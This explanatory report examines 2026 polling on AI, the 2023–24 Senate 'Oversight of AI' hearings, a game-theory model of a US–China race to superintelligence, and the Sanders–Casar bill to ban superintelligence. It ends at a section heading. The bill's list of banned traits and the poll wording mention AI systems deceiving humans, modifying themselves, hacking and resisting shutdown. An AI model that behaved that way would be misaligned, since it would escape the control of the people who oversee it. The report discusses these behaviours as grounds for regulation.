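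Younger people may also have different concerns. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 onwards) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964). Most people in their twenties have a whole career ahead of them, and many boomers have retired. Generation Z was also much more opposed to the military using AI to select targets. These worries are good reasons to call AI a threat, but a ban on more powerful systems would only partly address them.

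General concern hardly varied by age in that poll. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 78% in Generation Z, 81% among millennials (born from 1981 to 1996), 79% in Generation X and 82% among boomers. Only people born before 1946 were less concerned, at 72%. With differences this small, minor changes in question wording could easily make either the young or the old appear more concerned.

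The difference in questions does not explain everything, because YouGov also asked about the pace of AI in late May and early June, and 28% of adults under 45 said it was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. But the under-45 group combined Generation Z with most millennials. In March, 12% of millennials were very excited about AI, three times the share in Generation Z or Generation X. If people in their thirties and early forties are the most relaxed about AI, their answers could hide the concern of people in their twenties.

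Young people may also have become more negative about AI recently. Gallup found that between 2025 and 2026, trust in businesses' use of AI fell especially sharply among adults aged 18 to 29, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes younger adults as deeply sceptical. So an age pattern from 2023 may no longer hold.

The samples may also explain part of the difference. The AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters from opt-in web panels, and young people who vote regularly or join such panels may not resemble others their age. AP-NORC's panel should represent young adults better. To find out which explanation matters most, a pollster would have to ask one sample about both the pace of AI and a choice of policies, and break the results into narrow age groups.

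### How much the issue weighs in voting

Opposition to superintelligence can be common without deciding many votes. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June. Of these, 27% thought AI would likely cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

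Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did put AI in their top two, so roughly two-thirds of the people who ranked AI that high did not think extinction likely. They presumably ranked it there for other reasons, such as jobs or electricity bills.

The headline of Jain's article, that these voters "don't care", overstates the poll's results. Respondents could choose only two issues, so someone very worried about AI may still have put the cost of living and health care first. People may also say that extinction is likely without having thought much about it, or expect it so far in the future that this year's election seems irrelevant. The poll was also taken before the worst of the summer's incidents, so AI may have ranked higher by autumn.

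Before the November midterm elections, Mousicos suggested that fear of AI could influence who controlled Congress. The 58% opposed to companies building superintelligence is weak support for this, because it doesn't show how strongly people felt or whether they saw a difference between the candidates. Many candidates in both parties were campaigning against the expansion of AI, according to Claims Journal. Where both candidates in a race did so, voters could not use the issue to choose between them.

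Neither party had much of an advantage on the issue. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would handle it better. Respondents disapproved of Trump's handling of AI by 67% to 31%, but people who dislike a president tend to rate him poorly on every subject, so it is hard to tell how much this reflects their view of his AI policy.

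## The US Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024: how advanced AI came to be treated as inevitable

Pollsters can offer people the option of stopping AI development, but legislators will pass a law to stop it only if they think stopping is possible. In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, concludes that company witnesses often presented AI as unstoppable and that senators adopted this view. The official records support part of her account, but they also show senators and witnesses proposing licences that could have stopped some development.

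### What Leach analysed

Three of the hearings dealt with general rules for AI, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes and testimony from industry insiders. The 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony between them. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented. She then marked passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, grouped them by theme, and wrote memos on what the participants took for granted about AI. She identified three shared assumptions, each of which makes restraint look less attractive.

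| Assumption | Example from the hearings | How it weakens the case for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| AI has tremendous benefits | Sam Altman of OpenAI hoped AI would one day help cure cancer | Restraint looks costly |
| AI is inevitable | William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the genie was out of the bottle | Restraint looks futile |
| American AI serves American values ("AI nationalism") | Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce Communist Party values | Restraint looks like a gift to China |

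Leach also found that senators dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change, but Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach doubts that AI will ever deliver what companies promise. Progress since the hearings has weakened that view, but her account of what people said doesn't depend on it.

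Her method has limits. She coded the testimony by herself, looked specifically for assumptions that favour the industry, and reports representative quotations without counting them, so it is unclear how often witnesses said the opposite. She describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but she lists only eight of the 21 as purely from the industry and five more as linked to it through a former job or a second role. Her material starts in 2023, so it can't show whether senators saw AI as inevitable before then.

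### How company witnesses presented the choice

Dally testified on 12 September 2023 alongside Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Dally argued that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle because the algorithms were public and anyone could send the software around the world instantly. Leach pairs this with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May, four months earlier, so he did not get the idea from Dally's testimony, though he may have absorbed it from the industry in other ways.

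Altman contrasted releasing powerful AI gradually, which would give people and institutions time to adjust, with building it in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach calls this a false dichotomy because it leaves out the option of not building it. She acknowledges that Altman never said AI was inevitable and that she is inferring this assumption from how he spoke.

Other parts of Altman's testimony fit her reading less well. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the May hearing, he suggests that the government might require licences for the "development and release" of models above some level of capability. The government could then prevent a company from building such a model by refusing it a licence.

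Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for a narrower approach, "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. She said there was no need to "slam the brakes on innovation". Her principle rules out a ban on building superintelligence, whatever the evidence about its dangers, because such a ban would regulate the technology itself.

### How Blumenthal ruled out a pause

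The July 2023 hearing was the most likely to include a debate about a pause, because two of its three witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for one. The third witness was Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Senator Blumenthal began by describing "an inexorable flow of development". He added, "We can condemn it, we can regret it, but it is real." Later he mentioned the experts who wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He explained that AI had become a gold rush, with no rules and few law enforcers. He then agreed with Senator Josh Hawley about keeping AI work in America, and the witnesses answered his question about which countries were America's closest competitors.

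The lack of rules in the AI gold rush is a poor reason to think a pause impossible, because Congress can write rules. Blumenthal knew this, since he had called the hearing to prepare "real laws, enforceable laws". Earlier that afternoon he had cited the Manhattan Project and the moon landing as proof that the country could do what people thought unthinkable. He was confident that the government could build new defences against superhuman AI, but not that it could get companies to pause.

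Leach goes too far in concluding that neither Blumenthal nor Altman would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. Blumenthal dismissed a general halt, but he proposed licences for high-risk development, independent testing and a regulator with real enforcement powers. In May he had said that some uses of AI, including some commercial invasions of privacy, were so risky that Congress should restrict or even ban them.

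In their opening statements, the two scientists who had signed the pause letter did not ask for a pause either. Bengio wanted licences, limits on systems with unacceptable risks, and much more safety research. Russell wanted a kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and mandatory recalls of systems that break the rules. These proposals mostly concern how to control AI. But Russell also expected researchers to eventually develop provably safe AI. The law could then require AI to be provably safe, which would amount to a conditional prohibition on superintelligence.

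Blumenthal's sense of inevitability had weakened by the last hearing, in 2024. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, he said that testimony had reassured him that the horse was "not out of the barn". He still feared that Congress would act too late, and he again compared the industry to a gold rush.

### The argument from inevitability

Nobody at these hearings set out the whole argument, but the remarks that Leach collected fit together as follows:

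1. Someone will build superintelligence.
2. If one company or country holds back, another will build it instead.
3. Governments should therefore concentrate on how it is built and who controls it.

The money involved is good evidence that someone will build advanced AI. Russell estimated that AI matching or exceeding humans in every relevant way would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which Leach calculates is more than 200 times the value of the US stock market. Russell called this value "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". He had also seen estimates that start-ups pursuing such AI were receiving about $10 billion a month.

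Dally's evidence is weaker, because it concerns AI that already exists. Governments can't recall published algorithms, but nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligent system from them. Bengio told the senators that very few companies could train the largest models, so governments could still intervene in that training.

Calling advanced AI inevitable also leaves open when it will arrive. Bengio thought superhuman AI might be a few years or a couple of decades away. Someone who believes humanity will eventually build superintelligence can still want a 20-year prohibition, if safety researchers would use the time well.

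Governments may still have reason to prohibit superintelligence, rather than only shape how it is built, even if someone will certainly build it. Some fraud is inevitable too, and governments prohibit it because that makes it rarer. The comparison is imperfect because a country can survive a few undetected frauds, while a single uncontrolled superintelligence might be enough for a catastrophe. Bengio guessed that good regulation could make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely but could not remove the risk, especially from people who ignore the rules, so he also wanted research on defences.

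### Does restraint only change who builds it?

The strongest argument against a halt is that rivals would continue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, who warned that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. In July 2023 Russell had told senators that Americans slightly overstated the Chinese threat, because Chinese developers mostly built inferior copies of American systems. Alibaba's plan suggests that Russell's assessment is a poor basis for policy now.

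Roussel and colleagues used game theory to work out when a state would gain from pausing. In their model, two states compete, and each either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A state that races is more likely to beat a rival that pauses. But if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, which harms both states equally.

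Suppose the states are equally capable and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, so it counts as −2. With the settings that Roussel and colleagues use for well-informed rivals, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Their formulas then give one state these average results:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.50 | −0.06 |
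| This state races | 0.45 | 0.13 |

For example, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. Each win is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 on average, and 0.82 × 0.55 is about 0.45.

A state does better by pausing if its rival pauses (0.50 against 0.45) and by racing if its rival races (0.13 against −0.06). Both states do best when both pause. The claim that restraint only changes who builds superintelligence is therefore a reasonable objection to one state pausing alone, but a weak objection to a joint pause.

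The result depends on how bad losing control would be. With the same settings, both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state should pause even when its rival races. Governments that disagree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether to pause, even if both reason correctly.

When one state is ahead, the model has another possible outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Opponents of a unilateral halt fear a very similar outcome.

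The model may make a pause look better than it would be in reality, because it assumes that pausing removes all risk of losing control. It also assumes that one of the states ends up with superintelligence even when both pause, so it supports delaying superintelligence to make it safe but does not cover a permanent ban. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

### The difficulty of verification

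A state that will pause only if its rival also pauses needs to know what the rival is doing. Roussel and colleagues mention this problem only in a footnote, but it may be the hardest part of any agreement. Each side would have to trust that the other had no secret project, because the table shows that a state gets the worst of the four results if it pauses while its rival secretly races.

Dally's point about software is much stronger here because software is easy to copy and hide. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may also look from the outside like one that runs chatbots. Bengio warned that even if countries agreed on rules, someone could move to a country that had not agreed to them. Senator Richard Durbin said in May that a US agency would have no power over AI arriving from abroad.

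Hardware is relatively easy to monitor. Altman told Durbin that international standards sounded impractical but were workable, because developers depended on a limited supply of advanced chips and the United States had power over the companies involved. Amodei also saw bottlenecks in chips and chipmaking equipment. He argued that controlling this supply would give America "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead.

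Chip controls would probably work better for a delay than for a permanent ban. As researchers find more efficient methods, developers need fewer chips to train a model of a given ability, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres, and eventually a project might be too small to detect. The difficulty of verification is therefore a serious objection to a long ban, but a weaker one to a pause of a few years.

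### Precedents for restraint

Altman's main precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Blumenthal also cited genetics research, where he said scientific advances had led to international cooperation. These examples suggest that governments can sometimes restrain a powerful technology.

The nuclear precedents are less reassuring about how complete the restraint would be, because India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since the IAEA was founded in 1957. Limiting nuclear weapons to a few countries was still worthwhile, but limiting superintelligence to a few countries would not prevent a catastrophe if any one of them lost control of it. Durbin also noted that the US government had taken part in nuclear research from the start, whereas private companies lead the development of AI.

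Nuclear power is a closer precedent for a conditional prohibition. Russell said that reactor designers once had to show that a major accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years. The standard later rose to a million years and then to 10 million. Such standards let governments permit reactors without accepting whatever companies built. Engineers could meet them because they understood the materials and designs. But Russell said that the equivalent understanding of AI was in its infancy, so a comparable standard might stop superintelligence for a long time.

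### Can the prediction make itself true?

Each state in the table above does best by matching its rival, so whether the two race or pause could depend only on what each expects the other to do. If American and Chinese leaders both became convinced that a race was unavoidable, that belief alone could cause one.

Something similar can happen within a legislature. If senators believe a pause will never pass, they have little reason to draft one, and the lack of a bill then seems to confirm their belief. Waiting also makes AI development harder to halt. Leach cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that a society has the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, before money and habits have built up around it.

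Warnings about superintelligence may have the same effect as predictions that nobody can stop it. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) suggest in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that when campaigners say superintelligence is coming and needs strict regulation, investors may hear only that it is coming. They cite Altman's statement that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthis and colleagues did not measure how often investors respond this way, and one company's history is weak evidence for a general rule.

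Expectations are one cause of a race, but companies would want the profits from superintelligence even if nobody had ever called it inevitable. Many respondents to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey expected superhuman AI and still opposed it, so expecting superintelligence does not make people accept it.

### Does the wider debate show the same pattern?

Anthis and colleagues studied a much larger part of public debate than the six hearings, covering 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and almost 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They used software that represents words as points in space, with words used in similar ways close together, and treated clusters of these words as topics. One Twitter topic, which they labelled "existential risk", included "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out".

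They also held 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part both times. Many thought developers would inevitably keep building larger systems with more data and computing power. One said in 2021 that people would probably "keep pushing for the scale, whether that's good or bad", and that it was not for him to judge. Much like Blumenthal, he went from predicting what people would do to treating the choice as not his to make.

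But Anthis and colleagues identified three main debates about AI, one of which was whether to slow its development down or speed it up. Some interviewees wanted regulators to do more, while others favoured unrestricted development or thought that ethics was not their concern. The interviewees came from LinkedIn events about AI, and most were men, so their views are a poor guide to the public's.

The debate over whether to develop AI slowly or quickly is different from the debate over whether to build superintelligence or how to control it. Anthis and colleagues count support for measures like Europe's AI laws as favouring caution or a slowdown, but such laws mostly set conditions under which companies continue to develop AI. Someone who wants a permanent ban and someone who wants mandatory testing could both be on the "slow" side.

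Anthis and colleagues also describe *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), in which Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of coverage in *The New York Times*. They found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hopes for its benefits in areas such as health care. This concern was therefore growing in the press well before ChatGPT and the Senate hearings.

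Gilardi and colleagues examined the amount and tone of AI news and proposed four narratives. One stresses threats to humanity's survival, another immediate harms to society, and a third a balance of risks. The fourth, "effective accelerationism", favours faster technological progress. These categories describe attitudes to AI, not policies, so an article about human extinction could call for a prohibition, call for licences or propose no policy.

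Showing a shift from "whether" to "how" would require counting how often articles call for prohibition and how often they call for regulation each year. These three studies measure topics, sentiments and narratives, which don't separate the two. Some of the data also end too early. The Twitter posts that Anthis and colleagues analysed end less than a month after the 2023 pause letter, and the newspaper articles end more than a year before the Statement on Superintelligence put prohibition back in the news.

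## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: a bill, its poll and its critics

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Three years earlier, Senator Blumenthal had told a hearing that he did not expect a pause on AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In a poll taken soon after the announcement, 68% of likely voters supported the bill. But the pollsters asked about a ban and a pause together, and critics argue that the bill would also outlaw AI that companies already use.

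### What the bill would do

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban anyone in the United States from developing or deploying superintelligence, with no end date. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that this means any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (individual calculations). A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about a month.

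The pause would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

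The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, adds that the department would monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means losing the legal right to operate. The government would also have to pursue international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad.

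The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president. A president who opposed it could shorten it by staffing the department quickly and issuing weak rules, while a supportive one could prolong it by leaving posts empty. President Trump opposes a slowdown, so the pause might be short under him.

The ban would be permanent unless Congress passed another law to lift it. Sanders had previously cited a prohibition with conditions. In March 2026 he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the Statement on Superintelligence, including its conditions of scientific consensus and public support. The September bill dropped those conditions and left the decision to end the ban to elected politicians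 alone.

### Three definitions of superintelligence

The sponsors and the press have described the banned systems in different ways.

| Description | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Sanders on X, 3 September | A mind smarter than any human that can operate beyond human control |
| Official summary | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; also AI that could disempower humanity |
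| Bill text, as Stan reports it | AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks; also AI that could destroy or disempower humanity |

Sanders' definition is the narrowest, because it excludes a superintelligence that people can control. The official summary, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has the broadest, because it covers AI that only matches humans, which most researchers would call human-level AI. Axios notes that on the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the summary's definition could have covered a product already on sale.

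Public support for a ban also depends on whether the AI would match or exceed humans. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, far fewer people wanted a permanent ban on expert-level AI than on superhuman AI.

The bill goes further with a second category, "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes its definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Reason and Roll Call between them identify five:

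- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it
- hacking into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The press release also names the ability to subvert shutdown commands as a dangerous capability that the bill would ban.

The ban on these traits covers a company's internal use of a system as well as its public release, so it is stricter than a rule that only requires approval before release.

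### What the slogans appeal to

The press release describes the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The sponsors' main phrases match different public concerns.

| Phrase | Concern it addresses | Evidence that the public shares it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI oligarchs" | Concentrated power and distrust of companies | 65% called concentrated power a good reason not to build superhuman AI; 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies |
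| "Machines humans cannot control" | Loss of control | 66% called this a good reason not to build superhuman AI |
| "Less regulated than the average food truck" | Weak regulation | 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI |
| Making "a few billionaires into trillionaires" | Jobs and inequality | 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs |

Only the phrase about control is a direct argument for banning superintelligence. The complaint about oligarchs could equally support public ownership, and Sanders has proposed something similar. In June he introduced a bill to create a national investment fund from a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The September bill would ban superintelligence regardless of who owned it.

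Casar's comparison with food trucks supports regulation better than prohibition, because cities license and inspect food trucks so that they can operate safely. The comparison fits the bill's charters and approvals, but it doesn't justify outlawing a type of AI forever.

*Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) quotes the phrase about billionaires from an earlier interview. Casar wanted Democrats to become "AI populists" who side with working people. His bill would do little for workers whom existing AI can replace, although the pause might delay the next wave of automation.

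In the press release, the sponsors also present the bill as holding AI companies to their own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would stop or pause work if their AI became too dangerous for their safeguards. Those promises allowed work to resume once the safeguards were adequate, so they are a precedent for the pause but not for a permanent ban.

Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, which supports the sponsors' claim that people inside the industry are alarmed. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of current development. But he called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is weaker than supporting a permanent ban.

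### The Data for Progress poll

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill and published the results on 9 September, before the sponsors introduced it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently prohibiting superintelligence, while 25% were opposed.

| Group | Support |
|---|---|
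| Democrats | 72% |
| Independents and third-party voters | 70% |
| Republicans | 63% |
| All likely voters | 68% |

With a typical allowance for weighting, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points, so sampling error cannot explain the majority. The question's wording is a bigger source of doubt, because Common Dreams only paraphrases it and does not mention whether respondents read arguments against the bill or heard about prison sentences.

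The meaning of the poll's results could depend heavily on how the question was worded. Common Dreams describes the banned programs as able to surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. If voters read something similar, they supported a ban on machines that resist control, while the bill would also ban a superintelligence that obeyed every command. Whether the question named Sanders would also matter, because the AI Policy Institute's poll on the White House Accord suggests that some people judge an AI policy partly by the politician behind it. The 63% support among Republicans would be much more impressive if they knew the bill was his.

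Even with ideal wording, one figure for a package cannot show how many people support each part. For example, the following group of 100 voters would produce the published result.

| View | People | Answer on the package |
|---|---|---|
| Want both the pause and the permanent ban | 30 | Support |
| Want the pause, mildly dislike the permanent ban | 38 | Support |
| Want the pause, strongly dislike the permanent ban | 10 | Oppose |
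| Want neither | 15 | Oppose |
| Not sure | 7 | Not sure |

In this group, 78 people want the pause and only 30 want the permanent ban, but 68 support the package because many accept the ban to get the pause. Alternatively, all 68 supporters might want the ban, along with some opponents who rejected the package because they dislike pauses or new government departments. Support for the ban alone would then be higher than 68%.

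The Future of Life Institute's survey makes the first possibility more likely, because 64% of its respondents supported an immediate pause and only 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Support for the ban alone was probably above 30%, since some people would prefer a permanent ban to no restriction, but the Data for Progress poll does not show how much higher it was.

A support/oppose question also implies that the alternative is the status quo. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for a ban fell sharply when safety standards were the alternative. Congress is likely to consider standards alongside any ban, so the 68% probably overstates how many voters would still support Sanders' bill after hearing about the alternatives.

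A better poll would randomly split its sample into four groups and ask one about the ban, one about the pause, one about the department and one about the whole package. The bill's name now poses another problem for pollsters. Roll Call reports that Trump said in September he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If his usage spreads, some people may think a ban on superintelligence would ban all AI.

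### Would the bill ban today's AI?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would make today's AI illegal. Schlangen points out that the sponsors said in a September press release announcing the bill that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill bans both abilities, so it would outlaw the leading companies' current systems if the sponsors are right about what AI can do.

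This is a strong objection to calling the bill a ban on superintelligence. A model that is good at hacking or writing AI code may still be far worse than people at many other tasks, so the list would extend the ban to systems that nobody would call superintelligent.

The objection is weaker against the bill itself, because the sponsors seem to want some current systems off the market. When they announced the bill, Casar called for Congress to "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". He later said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped the technology would lead to medical breakthroughs. A hospital's image-reading software would presumably remain legal, but the general-purpose models that can help scientists find new drugs can often also write code and hack.

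The official summary implies a milder approach, in which the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and companies could keep the rest of the system. This is hard to reconcile with a rule against even possessing a system with a listed trait, unless companies have time to remove the trait before prosecutors can charge them.

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in law generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so an engineer could train a model for an innocent purpose and then find it has a banned ability. Whether that was reckless would depend on how likely the ability had seemed before training. "Could lead to" superintelligence is also a vague standard to apply when someone faces prison.

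But a law that punished only intentional violations would miss the danger that worries the sponsors, because no company intends to lose control of its AI. If a company ignored clear warnings and released a dangerous system, prosecutors would need a rule against recklessness to hold anyone responsible. Clearer tests for each trait would answer Schlangen's objection better than limiting the law to intentional acts.

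### Objections to a permanent, unilateral ban

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, opposed the bill on the day Sanders announced it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, until people know much more about regulating AI and aligning it with human goals. He also wants a federal AI agency, but he rejects a permanent ban by the United States alone. He noticed that Sanders' first post about the bill mentioned only the pause, which he considers the defensible part.

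The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, took a similar position. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". So even some people who fear superintelligence would accept most of the bill without its central provision.

The most common objection is that China would continue while the United States stopped. Sanders replied, in his conversation with Cappelletti, that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States and China could do the same. He urged Trump to discuss a ban with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

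The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better precedent for a joint ban than for the bill, because both countries destroyed missiles and inspected each other's sites. The bill would stop American developers first and direct the government to seek agreements afterwards. That could weaken the American negotiating position, because China might otherwise have to make concessions in return for American restraint. Export controls on chips would still give the United States some influence, though it probably wouldn't last for decades.

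Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He responded that no other industry lets companies choose their own voluntary limits according to how much risk they are willing to accept. This is a good argument for binding rules over voluntary ones, but it does not address what China would do.

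Enforcement at home would be difficult too. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations measures the size of a training run, so developers who found more efficient methods could build stronger systems without reaching it. The list of banned traits would still apply to those systems, but the department would have to find and test them. If someone built a superintelligence that could outwit its makers, officials might be unable to destroy it, so the penalties would have to work mainly by deterring people from building one.

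### A ban with a regulator attached

Earlier bills in Congress had mentioned superintelligence without proposing to forbid it. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises the bill's definition of superintelligence as AI that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains and potentially modify itself to escape control. The definition in Sanders' official summary is similar, but instead of a ban, Hawley's bill would direct the government to prepare ways to contain such systems and even to consider nationalisation.

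The Office of Rep. Sherman justified another bill, which would fund research on catastrophic risks, partly on the grounds that a pause was unlikely.

Sanders and Casar therefore brought Congress a concrete proposal not to build superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that British legislators made a similar proposal the same month. Yet most of the American bill's detail concerns how to control AI that falls short of superintelligence: who grants charters, who reviews plans, who approves a release and when the pause ends.

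The ban and the department are compatible. A government that bans superintelligence needs officials who can judge how close a system is to the limit, and powerful AI below the limit would still need rules. But in negotiation, Congress could drop the permanent ban and keep the department, which would satisfy Marcus. It could also ban superintelligence without creating a department, though courts would then have to interpret the definition with little expert help.

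The department itself has opponents. In the week of the announcement, all the G20 countries endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast. Someone who agreed with the ban could therefore vote against the bill because of how it would regulate other AI.

### From a broad ban to a "skinny bill"

Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that Democrats with presidential ambitions were avoiding Sanders' call for a pause. It also noted that most Democrats asked about his data-centre moratorium in late 2025 had rejected it, but by August candidates across the political spectrum wanted state-level pauses on data centres. That shift is a reason not to dismiss the ban for having few early backers among politicians, although data centres, unlike superintelligence, are a local nuisance.

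According to Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, progressives already regarded the bill as a top priority for Congress and for the Democratic Party's potential presidential candidates when Sanders and Casar introduced it. Two of those potential candidates, the governors Wes Moore and Gavin Newsom, had just announced measures to regulate or oversee AI. Cappelletti judged that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

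In November Casar called for a narrower ban, posting "Ban RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The day before his post, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

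According to Reason, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against AI self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. He wanted the restriction to last only until people had better control of the situation. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

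The narrower ban may have similar public support. In ControlAI's January 2025 British poll, prohibiting self-improving AI was about as popular as prohibiting AI smarter than humans. But the narrower ban would be at least as hard to define. Engineers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so legislators would have to decide how much of the work AI could do before a company broke the law. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, but Schlangen found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

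In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged both a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported. Congress had not passed the bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not become law before the current session ends in January.

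## The autumn 2026 dispute over limits, slowdowns and human control

While Sanders and Casar campaigned for their ban, company leaders and the White House argued about the milder measures of slowdowns, audits and limits on how capable AI may become. Nearly everyone wanted humans to stay in control, but they meant different things by control, and only some thought that superintelligence should not be built without it.

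### Company leaders call for a slowdown

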